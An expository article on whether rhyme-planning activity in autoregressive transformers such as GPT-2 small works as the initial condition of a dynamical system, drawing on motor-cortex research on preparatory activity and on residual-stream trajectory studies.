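# Whether planned outputs in autoregressive transformers can be understood as initial conditions of a dynamical system

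## Dynamical states, initial conditions and how a transformer generates text

Autoregressive transformers are the neural networks behind most of today's language models. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling routine picks one, and the network runs again on the longer text. This loop doesn't require the network to work on any word beyond the next, but researchers keep finding activity inside these networks that relates to words several tokens away. There are two ideas about how this activity could lead to the later word. It might be a record of the word that later computation looks up, or it might be an initial condition, the starting point of a process that produces the word as it unfolds.

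Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied models about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. They used first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for which a good second line would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night". They trained linear probes, each a single matrix and a bias vector, to predict a word from the network's activity at one place. The rhyme word came, on average, eight tokens after the newline that ends the first line. At that newline, before the model had written any of the second line, the probes predicted the rhyme word far better than similar probes predicted the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text, where they did about as well as guessing from word frequencies. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Google's Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline activity.

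Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) earlier reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where activity for "rabbit" preceded a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the alternative improvisation, in which the model chooses a rhyme only at the final word. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide planning into a forward part, which creates a representation of the goal word early on, and a backward part, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. Those who see the newline activity as a record and those who see it as an initial condition can agree about the forward part, but they disagree about the backward part.

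Neuroscientists have had the same debate about the motor cortex, where activity shortly before a movement predicts the movement. The term "initial condition" comes from dynamical systems theory, where it has an exact meaning.

### States and starting points

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, start by asking how much one must know about a system's past inputs, given its present input, to determine its present output. Chen, in *State-Space Models*, calls a system static if the present input is enough. A calculator's square-root key, for example, gives 3 for 9 whatever anyone typed before. A bathtub is dynamic because its water level depends on everything that has run in and out since it was last empty. But the present level and the coming flow are enough to predict the level ten minutes from now, without knowing that history.

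The water level is the bathtub's **state**. A state is the set of variables whose present values, together with any later input, determine the system's future behavior. *State-space Models* (Frazzoli, 2011) describes it as a summary of the past for predicting the future.

A photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point shows that the angle is zero, but not whether the bob is moving left, moving right or hanging still, and each case leads to a different future. The angle and angular velocity together determine every later position, regardless of who pushed the pendulum or when. They form a **complete state**, meaning that the earlier history adds no information about the future. The word "complete" is strictly redundant, but people often use "the state" to mean only some of a system's variables, such as the pendulum's angle, even when those variables don't determine its future.

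The **transition rule** is the function that turns the state at one step into the state at the next. For a frictionless pendulum of length L, with angle θ, angular velocity ω, gravity g and a short time step Δt, it is approximately:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + Δt · ω(k)

ω(k+1) = ω(k) − Δt · (g/L) · sin θ(k)

Applying the rule repeatedly produces a **trajectory**, which is a sequence of states. The **initial condition** is the state where the trajectory starts. If someone holds the bob 20 degrees to one side and lets go, for instance, the initial condition is an angle of 20 degrees and a velocity of zero. Any state can be an initial condition, depending on when we start the clock, so a state in mid-swing is the initial condition for the rest of the swing. Calling some activity an initial condition therefore tells us little unless we can also identify the complete state it belongs to and the rule that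 carries that state forward.

An **input** is anything that enters from outside the state while the system runs, such as a push, which would add a term to the second equation. An **autonomous system** receives no input and has a fixed transition rule. An undisturbed pendulum is autonomous, but it stops being so if somebody shortens the string in mid-swing, even without touching the bob, because the string's length L is part of the rule.

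How much the starting point matters depends on the inputs. Frazzoli shows that in a linear system, the contributions of the starting point and the inputs add up. For example, a bathtub that starts with 50 litres and gains a litre a minute holds 60 after ten minutes, 50 from the start and 10 from the tap. In nonlinear systems, including transformers, the two contributions can't in general be separated this way.

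Applying these definitions involves two choices, and both will matter for language models. One is the choice of state. Frazzoli points out that a system has infinitely many possible ones. Two photographs of the pendulum taken a known short time apart would serve as well as its angle and velocity, so a state can consist of stored history. In some systems it has to, and Frazzoli's example is a pure delay, such as a phone line on which everything arrives two seconds late. Predicting what will come out over the next two seconds requires everything that went in over the last two. Some texts are stricter, and a handout from IIT Kanpur reserves the word "state" for the smallest sufficient set of variables. The question here is whether anything in a transformer plays this role at all, so a state only needs to be sufficient, even if it is larger than necessary.

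The other is the boundary between system and environment, which MIT's course handout *Some useful definitions* calls "a matter of descriptive convenience". A push is an input if the hand is outside the system. Including the hand and its owner removes that input but makes the state much larger. One can likewise treat a random outcome, such as the token a language model samples, as an input from outside, or keep it inside the system and require only that the state determine the probabilities of what follows.

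The pendulum also shows why a successful probe can't settle whether the rhyme word is a record or an initial condition. Release angle predicts the height of the swing on the far side, so a researcher who trained a probe on release angles could read off that height almost perfectly, even though no part of the pendulum retrieves a stored angle. We would expect good decoding in either case.

### One generation step in GPT-2 small

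Whether a transformer has a state of this kind depends on what it keeps from one moment to the next. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, is much smaller than current systems but has the same general design. It has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Pakniyat (2026) writes out its full computation in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*. The original transformer of 2017 had an encoder for a source text and a decoder for the output. Decoder-only models, such as GPT models, keep only the decoder.

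Suppose the couplet prompt comes to 16 tokens. The network holds a table with a row of 768 learned numbers for every vocabulary entry, and a second table with a row for every position. For each token it adds the two rows that apply:

h(i, 0) = E[token i] + P[i]

Here h(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, where layer 0 is the embedding. Such a vector is called a hidden state, which can be misleading here because it isn't necessarily a state in the sense used for the pendulum. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, to which each layer adds its output.

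Each layer adds to the stream twice. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position by itself:

a(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + Attention(h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1))

h(i, ℓ) = a(i, ℓ) + MLP(a(i, ℓ))

Both components first rescale their input to a standard mean and spread, which these formulas omit. The MLP expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so layer 3's contribution is still in the sum at layer 9 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

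Attention is the only place where positions exchange information. Each layer has 12 attention heads, and each head turns the vector at every position into three shorter ones of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position j, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

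weight(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/8) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m)/8), with the sum over all m ≤ i

It then mixes the value vectors in those proportions. The outputs of the 12 heads, joined end to end, make 768 numbers again. The layer multiplies these by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the stream.

The sum stops at i. This restriction, called the causal mask, means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At the newline, attention can fetch information about "fright" from just before. Adding a token at the end of the text doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions, so the layer-5 vector at "fright" is the same whether the text stops there or continues for a hundred tokens.

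After layer 12 the network has 16 finished vectors, and to continue the text it needs only the last. It rescales that vector and multiplies it by a matrix of 768 by 50,257, which is the embedding table turned on its side. The result is one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ), with the sum over all entries u in the vocabulary

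The user sets the temperature, τ. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a toy example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three words. Logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" give probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and doubling it lowers the probability to about 0.50. Krishnamurthy gives 0.90 and 0.46, which don't match the formula. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is deterministic because it always takes the most probable token.

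The sampling routine draws a token, say "and", and appends it as number 17. Because of the causal mask, reprocessing the first 16 tokens would give exactly the same results as before, so the software saves their keys and values from every layer in a key-value cache during the pass. For GPT-2 small, that is 12 layers times 12 heads times two vectors of 64 numbers, or 18,432 numbers per token, and close to 19 million for a full window of 1,024 tokens. On the next pass, only "and" has to go through the layers. At each layer it produces a query, a key and a value, and attends to the saved keys and values along with its own. The pass ends with a new set of probabilities.

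### What reaches the next step

Within a pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones, from layer 1 up to layer 12. This also holds between positions. Attention in layer 10 uses the outputs of layer 9 at the current position and earlier ones, so what layer 9 computed at the newline can affect layers 10 to 12 at later positions, but it can affect layer 3 there only by changing which token the model outputs. The pass is feedforward because it has no loop in which activity could circulate, and it ends after 12 layers however hard the next word is to predict. If the entire text counts as the input, a single pass is a static system in Chen's sense, like the square-root key, because the same text always gives the same probabilities.

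The loop closes outside the network, when the software appends the sampled token to the text. Only that token and the stored keys and values carry over to the next step. The software discards everything else, including the queries, the attention weights and the probabilities of the tokens that weren't chosen. It also discards the residual stream, but each layer computes its keys and values from the stream that enters it, so these retain some information about the stream. No layer follows layer 12 to turn its output into keys and values, so that output can affect later steps only through the choice of token.

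These two carriers differ greatly in how much information they can hold. A token is one choice out of 50,257, so it carries less than 16 bits, and the word "and" at the start of the second line reveals almost nothing about "night". The newline activity can therefore affect the rest of the line in any detail only through keys and values.

### Four candidates for the state

A transformer that writes a line of verse therefore has two indices that could serve as the "time" of a dynamical system, one counting layers and the other counting generated tokens. Pakniyat keeps them strictly apart and complains that control theorists routinely conflate them. GPT-2 small goes through 12 layers for every token it generates. If time is counted in tokens, there is more than one possible state, and sampling can be treated as inside or outside the system. Krishnamurthy takes the stored keys and values as the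 state and the sampled token as an action on it, while Pakniyat also describes generation as a system without outside control, with the text as its state and the sampling inside. These choices of time, state and boundary give four candidate systems.

| Candidate | The state would be | One step would be | The trajectory would start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | the residual stream at all positions, within one pass | one layer | the embeddings of the tokens |
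| Token positions | the hidden state at one position, in some chosen layer | the move to the next position | the hidden state at the newline |
| Key-value cache | all the keys and values stored so far | one more token, whose keys and values join the store | the cache at the end of the prompt |
| Token string | the text so far | one more sampled token at the end of the text | the prompt |

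## The initial-condition account of motor cortex and what it requires

Each candidate in the table has a starting point and a series of steps, but the starting point explains the steps only if it determines much of what happens in them. Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether this is true of the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives voluntary movement.

*Cortical Preparatory Activity* (Churchland, Cunningham et al., 2010) sets out two explanations for the neural activity that precedes a movement. On the **representational account**, this preparatory activity encodes features of the coming movement, such as its endpoint or speed, and other parts of the motor system use this information. On the **initial-condition account**, preparatory activity sets the state from which the activity during the movement develops, and needn't represent any particular feature.

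The most common version of the representational account treated preparatory activity as a weaker form of movement activity. A neuron that fires strongly during rightward reaches would fire weakly while the animal prepares a rightward reach, bringing the system closer to the threshold for moving. If so, a neuron should prefer the same movements during preparation as during movement.

### The delayed-reach experiment

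Churchland and colleagues studied three monkeys reaching from a central spot on a screen to a target. The target jittered when it appeared, and the monkey had to wait until the jitter stopped before reaching. The wait lasted up to a second, and the analysis covered only waits of more than 400 milliseconds so that preparatory activity had time to develop. Two of the monkeys reached in seven directions, over two distances and at two speeds. The third had to steer around virtual barriers, so many of its reaches were curved. This variety mattered because the endpoint, direction and velocity of simple reaches are so closely related that it's hard to tell which of them a neuron's activity reflects.

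The researchers recorded 310 neurons with single electrodes in the primary motor cortex and the neighboring premotor cortex. Two arrays implanted in the third monkey provided another 146 recordings, some of which mixed the signals of several neurons. For each neuron, the researchers correlated its average firing rates while the monkey prepared each type of reach with its average rates during the reaches themselves. The average correlations in the four data sets were only 0.21, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.13. A few neurons kept their preferences and others reversed them, but in most the two sets of rates were only weakly related. By the time the arm started to move, the average correlation was close to zero.

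That is bad news for the idea of preparation as weak movement activity, but it doesn't yet favor initial conditions. The cortex might encode the endpoint during preparation and the velocity during movement, or preparatory activity might have no lawful relation to movement activity at all. The initial-condition account needs a prediction of its own, and Churchland and colleagues derived one from a system of two units whose joint activity rotates at a steady speed. If unit 1 starts at a and unit 2 at b, then after a rotation through the angle φ their activities are approximately:

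unit 1 = a · cos φ − b · sin φ

unit 2 = a · sin φ + b · cos φ

After a quarter turn, unit 1 is at −b, so its activity depends entirely on where unit 2 started, and its own starting value has moved to unit 2. Recording only unit 1 would show almost no connection between "preparation" and "movement". In a simulation with 25 starting states, the correlation was 0.08. Across both units, however, a sets the strength of one pattern (a cosine in unit 1 together with a sine in unit 2), and b sets the strength of another. Starting values also set the strengths of patterns in linear systems in general, so it should be possible to infer each neuron's firing rate before a movement from the patterns in the whole population during it.

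To test this, the researchers used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. They reduced the movement activity of all the other neurons to k such patterns and fitted the remaining neuron's preparatory rate as a weighted sum of their strengths:

preparatory rate ≈ c + w(1)·s(1) + … + w(k)·s(k)

Here s(j) is the strength of pattern j in a given type of reach, and the fit determines the constant c and the weights w. The researchers fitted the weights on all but one type of reach and predicted the one left out. They ran the same regression with other explanatory variables, including target positions, peak speed, the full motion of the hand and the activity of the muscles. The population patterns gave the best predictions in all four data sets. The patterns did almost as well (94 to 97 percent of the original performance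 in the single-electrode data) when the researchers used only activity from movement onset onward, by which time the single-neuron correlations had vanished.

But this kind of comparison can only rank the variables included in it. Churchland and colleagues acknowledge that preparatory and movement activity might both encode some unmeasured feature, in which case the population patterns could have ranked first only because that feature wasn't tested. For some individual neurons, one of the other sets of variables fitted better.

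### Planning two movements at once

A better test is a case where the two accounts predict different activity. Meirhaeghe, Riehle and Brochier (2023), in *Parallel movement planning is achieved via an optimal preparatory state*, looked for one in monkeys that had to prepare two movements at once.

Two monkeys learned to grasp an object, either from the sides or with the tips of thumb and index finger, and then to pull it lightly or hard. In some blocks of trials, lights indicated the grip a second before the go signal. In others, the monkeys knew only the force in advance and learned the grip at the go signal. Both monkeys started moving sooner when they knew the grip in advance, one after 155 milliseconds instead of 263 and the other after 303 instead of 363.

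If a monkey that doesn't know which grip it will need represents both plans, some neurons should fire at their usual rate before a fingertip grip and others at their usual rate before a side grip. A dynamical system can't be in two states at once, so on the initial-condition account the best preparation is instead a single state somewhere between the two, from which the system can reach either quickly. Meirhaeghe and colleagues scaled each neuron's firing rate so that 0 was its usual rate for one grip and 1 its usual rate for the other. Shortly before the go signal, the values clustered in the middle rather than at the two ends. The population as a whole also stayed between its two single-grip states until about 100 milliseconds after the go signal, then joined the usual trajectory for whichever grip the lights had indicated.

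The position of this in-between state was related to behavior. In sessions where it lay closer to the state for one grip, not knowing the grip in advance delayed the monkeys less when they had to use that grip (a correlation of 0.78, against 0.03 for a random direction in the space of neural activity). The evidence from individual trials was less consistent. The closer the state was to the one for the fingertip grip, the sooner the monkeys began that grip, with an average correlation of −0.37 across sessions, but the corresponding correlation for the side grip was only 0.09.

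This counts against the monkey holding two complete plans at once, but not against representation in general, because activity that encoded "fingertip grip, probability one half" could also settle in the middle. A less interesting possibility is that the monkey prepared one grip on half the trials and the other grip on the rest. The firing rates on the 0-to-1 scale were averages over many trials, so they could still fall in the middle. In that case, reaction times would also depend on the prepared state.

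### When input continues during the movement

So far the starting state has had no competition from input. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, write the general case as:

dr/dt = h(r) + u

Here r is the list of firing rates in the motor cortex, h is the effect of the cortex's own connections, and u is input from elsewhere. In the strict form of the initial-condition account, u is negligible once a prepared movement is under way, so two different movements must come from different starting states.

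There is good evidence that u is not negligible. *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"*, a 2021 review, describes experiments on reaching mice in which silencing the motor thalamus, which sends signals to the motor cortex, disrupted both the cortical trajectories and the reach. But the motor cortex could need input that doesn't determine which movement it produces. In *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021) built a model in which a burst of input arrives at the start of every movement but is identical for all eight reaches. The differences between the reaches still come from the starting states, so input threatens the account only if it differs from one movement to another.

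Yin and colleagues found signs of that kind of input in two people with paralyzed hands who controlled a cursor through electrodes implanted in the brain. Some cursor movements took less than a second, and others in the same direction took about two seconds. Both began from similar activity in the motor cortex, but in the long ones the activity changed rapidly at first and then almost stopped changing while the cursor kept going. Without input, a system that follows a fixed rule always takes the same course from the same complete state. So either the input differed, as Yin and colleagues conclude, or the states already differed at the start in a part that the electrodes didn't record.

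Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) challenge this account most directly in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*. They built networks that combined artificial connections with firing rates recorded during a reaching task, and they attribute the changes in population activity throughout the reach to signals from outside the motor cortex, not to its internal dynamics. A fitted network is stronger evidence that outside input could produce the recorded activity than that it does so in the animal, so this preprint doesn't settle the question.

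If the cortex can receive instructions during the movement, why prepare at all? Schimel, Kao and Hennequin, in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, took this up with a simulated motor cortex of 200 neurons:

τ · dx/dt = −x + W·r + h + u(t)

In this equation x is the internal activation of the neurons, r their firing rates, W the matrix of connections between them and τ a time constant. The constant h (a vector here, unlike the function h above) maintains background activity, and u(t) is the input that controls the network. A fixed linear readout of the firing rates turns the joints of a model arm. Schimel and colleagues first showed that the same network could make the same reaches with u(t) confined either to the time before the movement or to the movement itself, so we can't infer which strategy a network uses from its ability to reach.

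They then let an optimization algorithm choose the input freely, with penalties for distance from the target, moving too early and large inputs. The best solution used input both before and after the go signal. With a delay of 300 milliseconds or more, the input before the signal was about 1.3 times as large as the input after it. Preparation made the reaches faster and reduced the total input. Most of a longer delay went unused, because the effect of input that came too early faded from the network's activity. When the task was two reaches in a row, the solution included a separate period of preparation for each, even without an enforced pause between them.

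How much a network gained from preparation depended on its wiring. In the simplest example, activity in a "source" unit flows into a "sink" unit. If the arm responds only to the sink, the controller can load the source in advance without moving the arm, and the network then drives much of the movement by itself. If it responds only to the source, the controller can load only the sink in advance. This doesn't help, because nothing flows back to the source, so the best strategy is to provide all its input during the movement. In larger networks, the benefit depended on how strongly activity that has no effect on the arm now will affect it later, and on how easily the network's activity moves in the directions that drive the arm. Preparation helps more when moving in those directions is hard. Together, these two quantities accounted for 93 percent of the variation in how much similar networks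 prepared, and for 69 percent in networks with other kinds of wiring.

This argument depends heavily on the penalty on input. Schimel and colleagues call their choice of penalty a major limitation, although preparation still helped when they penalized rapid changes in the input instead of its size. The model was also given the time of the go signal in advance, which a monkey usually doesn't know.

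Continuing input therefore weakens the initial-condition account without refuting it. The starting state does not determine the movement on its own, but it still influences it. One can study how much each contributes by varying the starting state while holding the input fixed, then varying the input while holding the starting state fixed.

### Why decoding can't separate the accounts

We would expect good decoding on either account, as with the pendulum's release angle, and it is also compatible with other accounts. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied monkeys about to follow a moving target with their eyes. Activity in the frontal eye fields before the movement predicted the movement, but they propose that this activity sets a gain, meaning how strongly visual motion will drive the eyes. In the pendulum,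 this is closer to the length of the string than to the release angle. *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex* (2026) suggests that some activity before visible limb movement comes from sensory signals from muscles that have already begun to contract.

The two main accounts can also both be true, because a plan can represent something and still work as an initial condition. Churchland and colleagues give the example of preparatory activity that represents the endpoint of a reach, followed by movement activity that represents what the muscles do. Some lawful process has to turn the first into the second, and the representation of the endpoint is the starting state of that process. The accounts differ only over what happens afterward, when the system might either continue from its present state or keep going back to the plan.

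### Five criteria

For activity that predicts a later action, in a brain or a language model, the initial-condition account then comes down to five conditions:

1. The activity belongs to a complete state.
2. One transition rule carries that state forward.
3. The later course depends mostly on the state and little on new input.
4. Changing the state changes the later course as the rule predicts.
5. The system moves on from the starting state and does not consult it again.

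Neuroscientists can only approximate a complete state. Electrodes reach a small fraction of the neurons, and Schimel and colleagues point out that the dynamics people infer from motor cortex may run partly through other brain areas and even through the body. In a language model, by contrast, a researcher can read and copy every number. The account also requires a single rule for all steps, because if a different rule applies at each step, the sequence of rules may explain the result better than the initial state does.

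The criterion about input has no natural cutoff. A starting state can determine nearly everything that follows or only make some outcomes more likely, so reporting how much it contributes is more informative than giving a yes-or-no answer.

Interventions on the state are easy to misread. In the model of Kao and colleagues, equally large changes to the starting state had different effects. Some altered the arm's movement, some altered later neural activity in ways that canceled out before reaching the arm, and some died away almost at once. Of the network's 200 state dimensions, only about eight mattered much for the movement. An intervention that does nothing may therefore have pushed the state in a direction that has little effect on movement, so the rule has to specify beforehand which changes should matter and what they should do.

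The effect of a disturbance needn't be proportional to its size, either. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, describes how researchers used light to disturb cortical activity in mice that were preparing to lick to one side. The activity either returned quickly to where it had been or switched to the state for the other side. A rule with two stable states would produce this result, and the review suggests that outside input helps to hold the activity in one of them. An effect on behavior doesn't by itself show that the altered activity was a starting state, because altering a stored record would change behavior too.

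The list therefore needs its fifth criterion, which is not part of the definition of an initial condition. That definition allows part of the state to stay fixed while the rest of the system refers to it, as happens with a thermostat. Suppose the state consists of the dial setting, the room temperature and whether the heater is on, and the weather outside doesn't change. This state is complete, one rule carries it forward, there is no new input, and a different setting leads to a different temperature as the rule predicts. The thermostat thus meets the first four criteria. But it repeatedly compares the room temperature with the dial setting, so the setting works as a stored record. The fifth criterion separates the thermostat from the pendulum, which has no access to its release angle once it is swinging.

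Motor cortex looks more like the pendulum. According to the 2019 review *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, population activity stays in one region of its state space during the delay and moves into other regions after the go signal. Its exact position at the signal correlates with the animal's reaction time. We would expect this if the movement starts from the prepared state, but a copy of the plan could survive in an unrecorded area. A more direct test is to intervene after the process has started. Turning the temperature dial at that point still changes later temperatures, but a pendulum's release angle can't be changed in mid-swing.

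## Layers as the steps of a trajectory

The first candidate in the table treats depth as time. The residual stream would change from layer to layer as the activity of a neural population changes over time, and one pass through GPT-2 small would be a trajectory of 12 steps. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) take this idea from neuroscience and cite the work on preparatory activity in the motor system. They concede that transformers have no built-in dynamics over time, but the residual stream does change at each layer, and one can study those changes with the same tools.

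### A layer as a step of Euler's method

If we combine what attention and the MLP add in one layer into a single function F, the update at position i is:

h(i, ℓ+1) = h(i, ℓ) + F_ℓ(h(i, ℓ), and the vectors at earlier positions)

This looks like a standard way of solving differential equations. An equation of the form dx/dt = f(x, t) gives the rate at which x changes at each moment. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve one on a computer, moves x forward in short steps and treats the rate as constant within each step:

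x(t+Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt · f(x(t), t)

The rule for the pendulum had this form, and so does a transformer layer if Δt is 1. *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) treats tokens as particles whose initial positions are the embeddings. Attention describes how the particles influence each other, and the MLP describes the motion of each particle that doesn't depend on the others. A more accurate numerical method would split one of these two parts into half-steps, so the researchers built a layer with half an MLP step before attention and half after it. Transformers with this layer outperformed ordinary ones with the same number of parameters. The analogy is therefore useful for design, but this result doesn't show that the layers of a trained model follow a smooth curve.

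For layers to be the steps of a continuous trajectory, neighboring layers would have to do similar things. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives a simple counterexample in which they don't. Suppose each layer adds the square of its weight, divided by the number of layers, and the weights alternate between +1 and −1. Every layer then adds the same amount, for a total of 1. A continuous version has to pass through the weights in between, whose squares are smaller, so its total is only 1/3, however many layers the network has. In experiments on image classification, *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) found smooth changes from layer to layer only in networks that had a smooth activation function and started training with the same weights in every layer. The networks without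 smooth changes were more accurate.

The initial-condition account does not require a smooth curve, though, because a system that moves in separate steps also has states, a transition rule and a starting point.

### Following the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They took one reading before attention and one before the MLP in each of the model's 32 layers, which gave 64 time steps. Each of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream vector correlated strongly with its own value one step later (above 0.8 even in the earliest layers), and the correlations rose with depth. The distance the vector moved per step stayed roughly constant at first and grew fastest in the last third of the model.

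The continuity is partly built in, because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each number in the vector against its rate of change across layers and found that it looped 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. But any quantity that fluctuates will trace loops in such a plot, because it rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that the displacement from layer to layer doesn't fully determine the computation, much as a pendulum's velocity doesn't determine its future without its angle.

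A perturbation test gives better evidence on whether the starting point matters. Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the activity to its two main components, laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over that plane, and moved the residual stream to each point while the model processed a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They did this at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31 and plotted the direction of travel over the next 12 steps. After a move at layer 0, the trajectory often ended far from its normal course, and moves at layer 31, where hardly any steps remained, had an even larger effect. Moves at layers 7, 15 and 23 left the trajectory closer to normal. In their results section, they therefore report the best recovery in the middle layers, but in the abstract and discussion they report it in the lower ones.

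This recovery resembles that of the mice whose cortical activity returned to its earlier state after a flash of light. But it also complicates the initial-condition account, because if trajectories from different starting points converge, the starting point has less influence on where they end. A planned word would then have to lie in directions that the layers don't correct. The recovery also may not come from the vector's own dynamics, since attention could have supplied the missing information again from other positions. The moved vectors were also unnatural, because every component outside the plane was set to its average value. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest swapping in activity from another text instead.

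### Ensembles of trajectories

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, looked for regularities across thousands of trajectories. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran them through GPT-2 medium (24 layers, width 1,024), and followed the last token of each chunk through the layers. The trajectories clustered tightly around a common path. Keeping only the 256 most important directions at each layer preserved most of the information in the model's predictions. These directions rotate slightly from one layer to the next.

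They then modeled the position x at a later layer t+τ from the position at layer t:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) · Λ(t, τ) · R(t)ᵀ · x(t) + w(t, τ)

The matrix R(t)ᵀ expresses the vector in terms of the main axes of the bundle at layer t. Λ stretches or shrinks it along each axis, and R(t+τ) turns it to match the axes at the later layer. The last term, w, is random noise whose variance grows by about 20 percent per layer. Even without the noise, a linear classifier could tell the extrapolated positions from the real ones with an accuracy of only 46 to 61 percent, where guessing would give 50.

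This is less impressive than it sounds, because R and Λ come from the spread of the real bundle at the two layers, so the extrapolated bundle is bound to have a similar shape. It also doesn't show that the model predicts where an individual token will go. Sarfati and colleagues point out that a real pass contains no randomness before sampling. The noise stands for everything that a linear map of one token's position leaves out, including the influence of the other tokens. The researchers suggest that meaning lies in how individual tokens depart from the common path. If so, two couplets with different planned rhymes would follow much the same path, and the equation would treat the difference between their plans as noise.

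But training produces the movement. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the trajectories ran in nearly parallel straight lines. When Sarfati and colleagues randomized only layers 13 to 24, the trajectories stopped advancing at layer 12. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models mostly fitted the same equation as the trained GPT-2, although the last layer deviated in Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models.

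Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested this kind of model on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. He followed average trajectories. The path for "dog", for instance, is the average over all positions where the next word is "dog". By his measure, only about 3 percent of a typical layer's step was nonlinear for these averages, compared with 17 percent for individual positions. Averaging removes much of what depends on context, so the average path looks simpler than the computation behind any one prediction. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which a linear map predicted one layer's vectors from the previous layer's almost perfectly, but predicting the next vector is easier than predicting the change, because much of the next vector is a copy of the last.

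Quemy also let the fitted equation run by itself from layer 0 in the 160M model, with fresh noise at every step. By the middle of the network, the simulated tokens were only about half as spread out as the real ones. He then gave each simulated token the deviations that one real token had shown at every layer. This brought the spread to between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real value, except at the final step, probably because each token carries something persistent that the fitted state, with only 16 dimensions, left out.

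### Which changes survive to the last layer

The full vector has thousands of dimensions, but they don't all matter equally. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured how small changes travel through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer they computed the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each input number affects each output number. Multiplying these matrices gives the combined effect of many layers.

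In Llama, the effect of the last layer alone was spread over about 436 directions by their measure, which weights each direction by its strength. The figure was 6.7 for all 32 layers together, and 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers. OLMo's figure was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the narrowing is learned. As in the simulated motor cortex of Kao and colleagues, a change in a random direction might therefore do almost nothing even if the starting state matters.

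Fernando and Guitchounts infer a limit on how many independent features one pass can carry from the embeddings to the output. But they passed each token's vector through each layer without the other tokens that attention would normally draw on. Their measurements therefore omit any change at "fright" that reaches the newline through attention. The matrices also describe only very small changes, and replacing one rhyme with another may be a large change. So the figure of about seven directions applies to an isolated token, and a whole couplet may well have more.

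### A new rule at every layer

These experiments treat the layers as successive steps, but each layer applies a different rule. *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (2021) also equates depth with time, while noting that transformers learn separate parameters for each layer. In GPT-2 small, each layer has about 7 million weights. A pendulum follows the same rule at every step, so we can predict its later motion from a few steps, but we can't predict what layer 9 will do to a vector from what layer 3 does to it.

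The measured differences between layers are large. Fernando and Guitchounts used a score that is 1 when a layer stretches or shrinks changes in its input along their existing directions, and close to 0 when it mostly turns them in new directions. In Llama, the score rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29. The directions in which one layer had its strongest effects also aligned no better than chance with the directions to which the next layer responded most.

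Some of the mathematical work avoids the problem by assuming that every layer uses the same weights. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, call the input sequence an initial condition and prove that tokens eventually merge into a single cluster in a simplified transformer with shared weights and no MLPs. They illustrate the clustering with ALBERT, a non-autoregressive language model that reuses its weights. Its tokens drew together over 24 layers, and more so when the researchers extended the run to 48. Models that reuse layers come closer to having one transition rule. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, however, so results about where a trajectory would settle in the long run don't apply to it directly.

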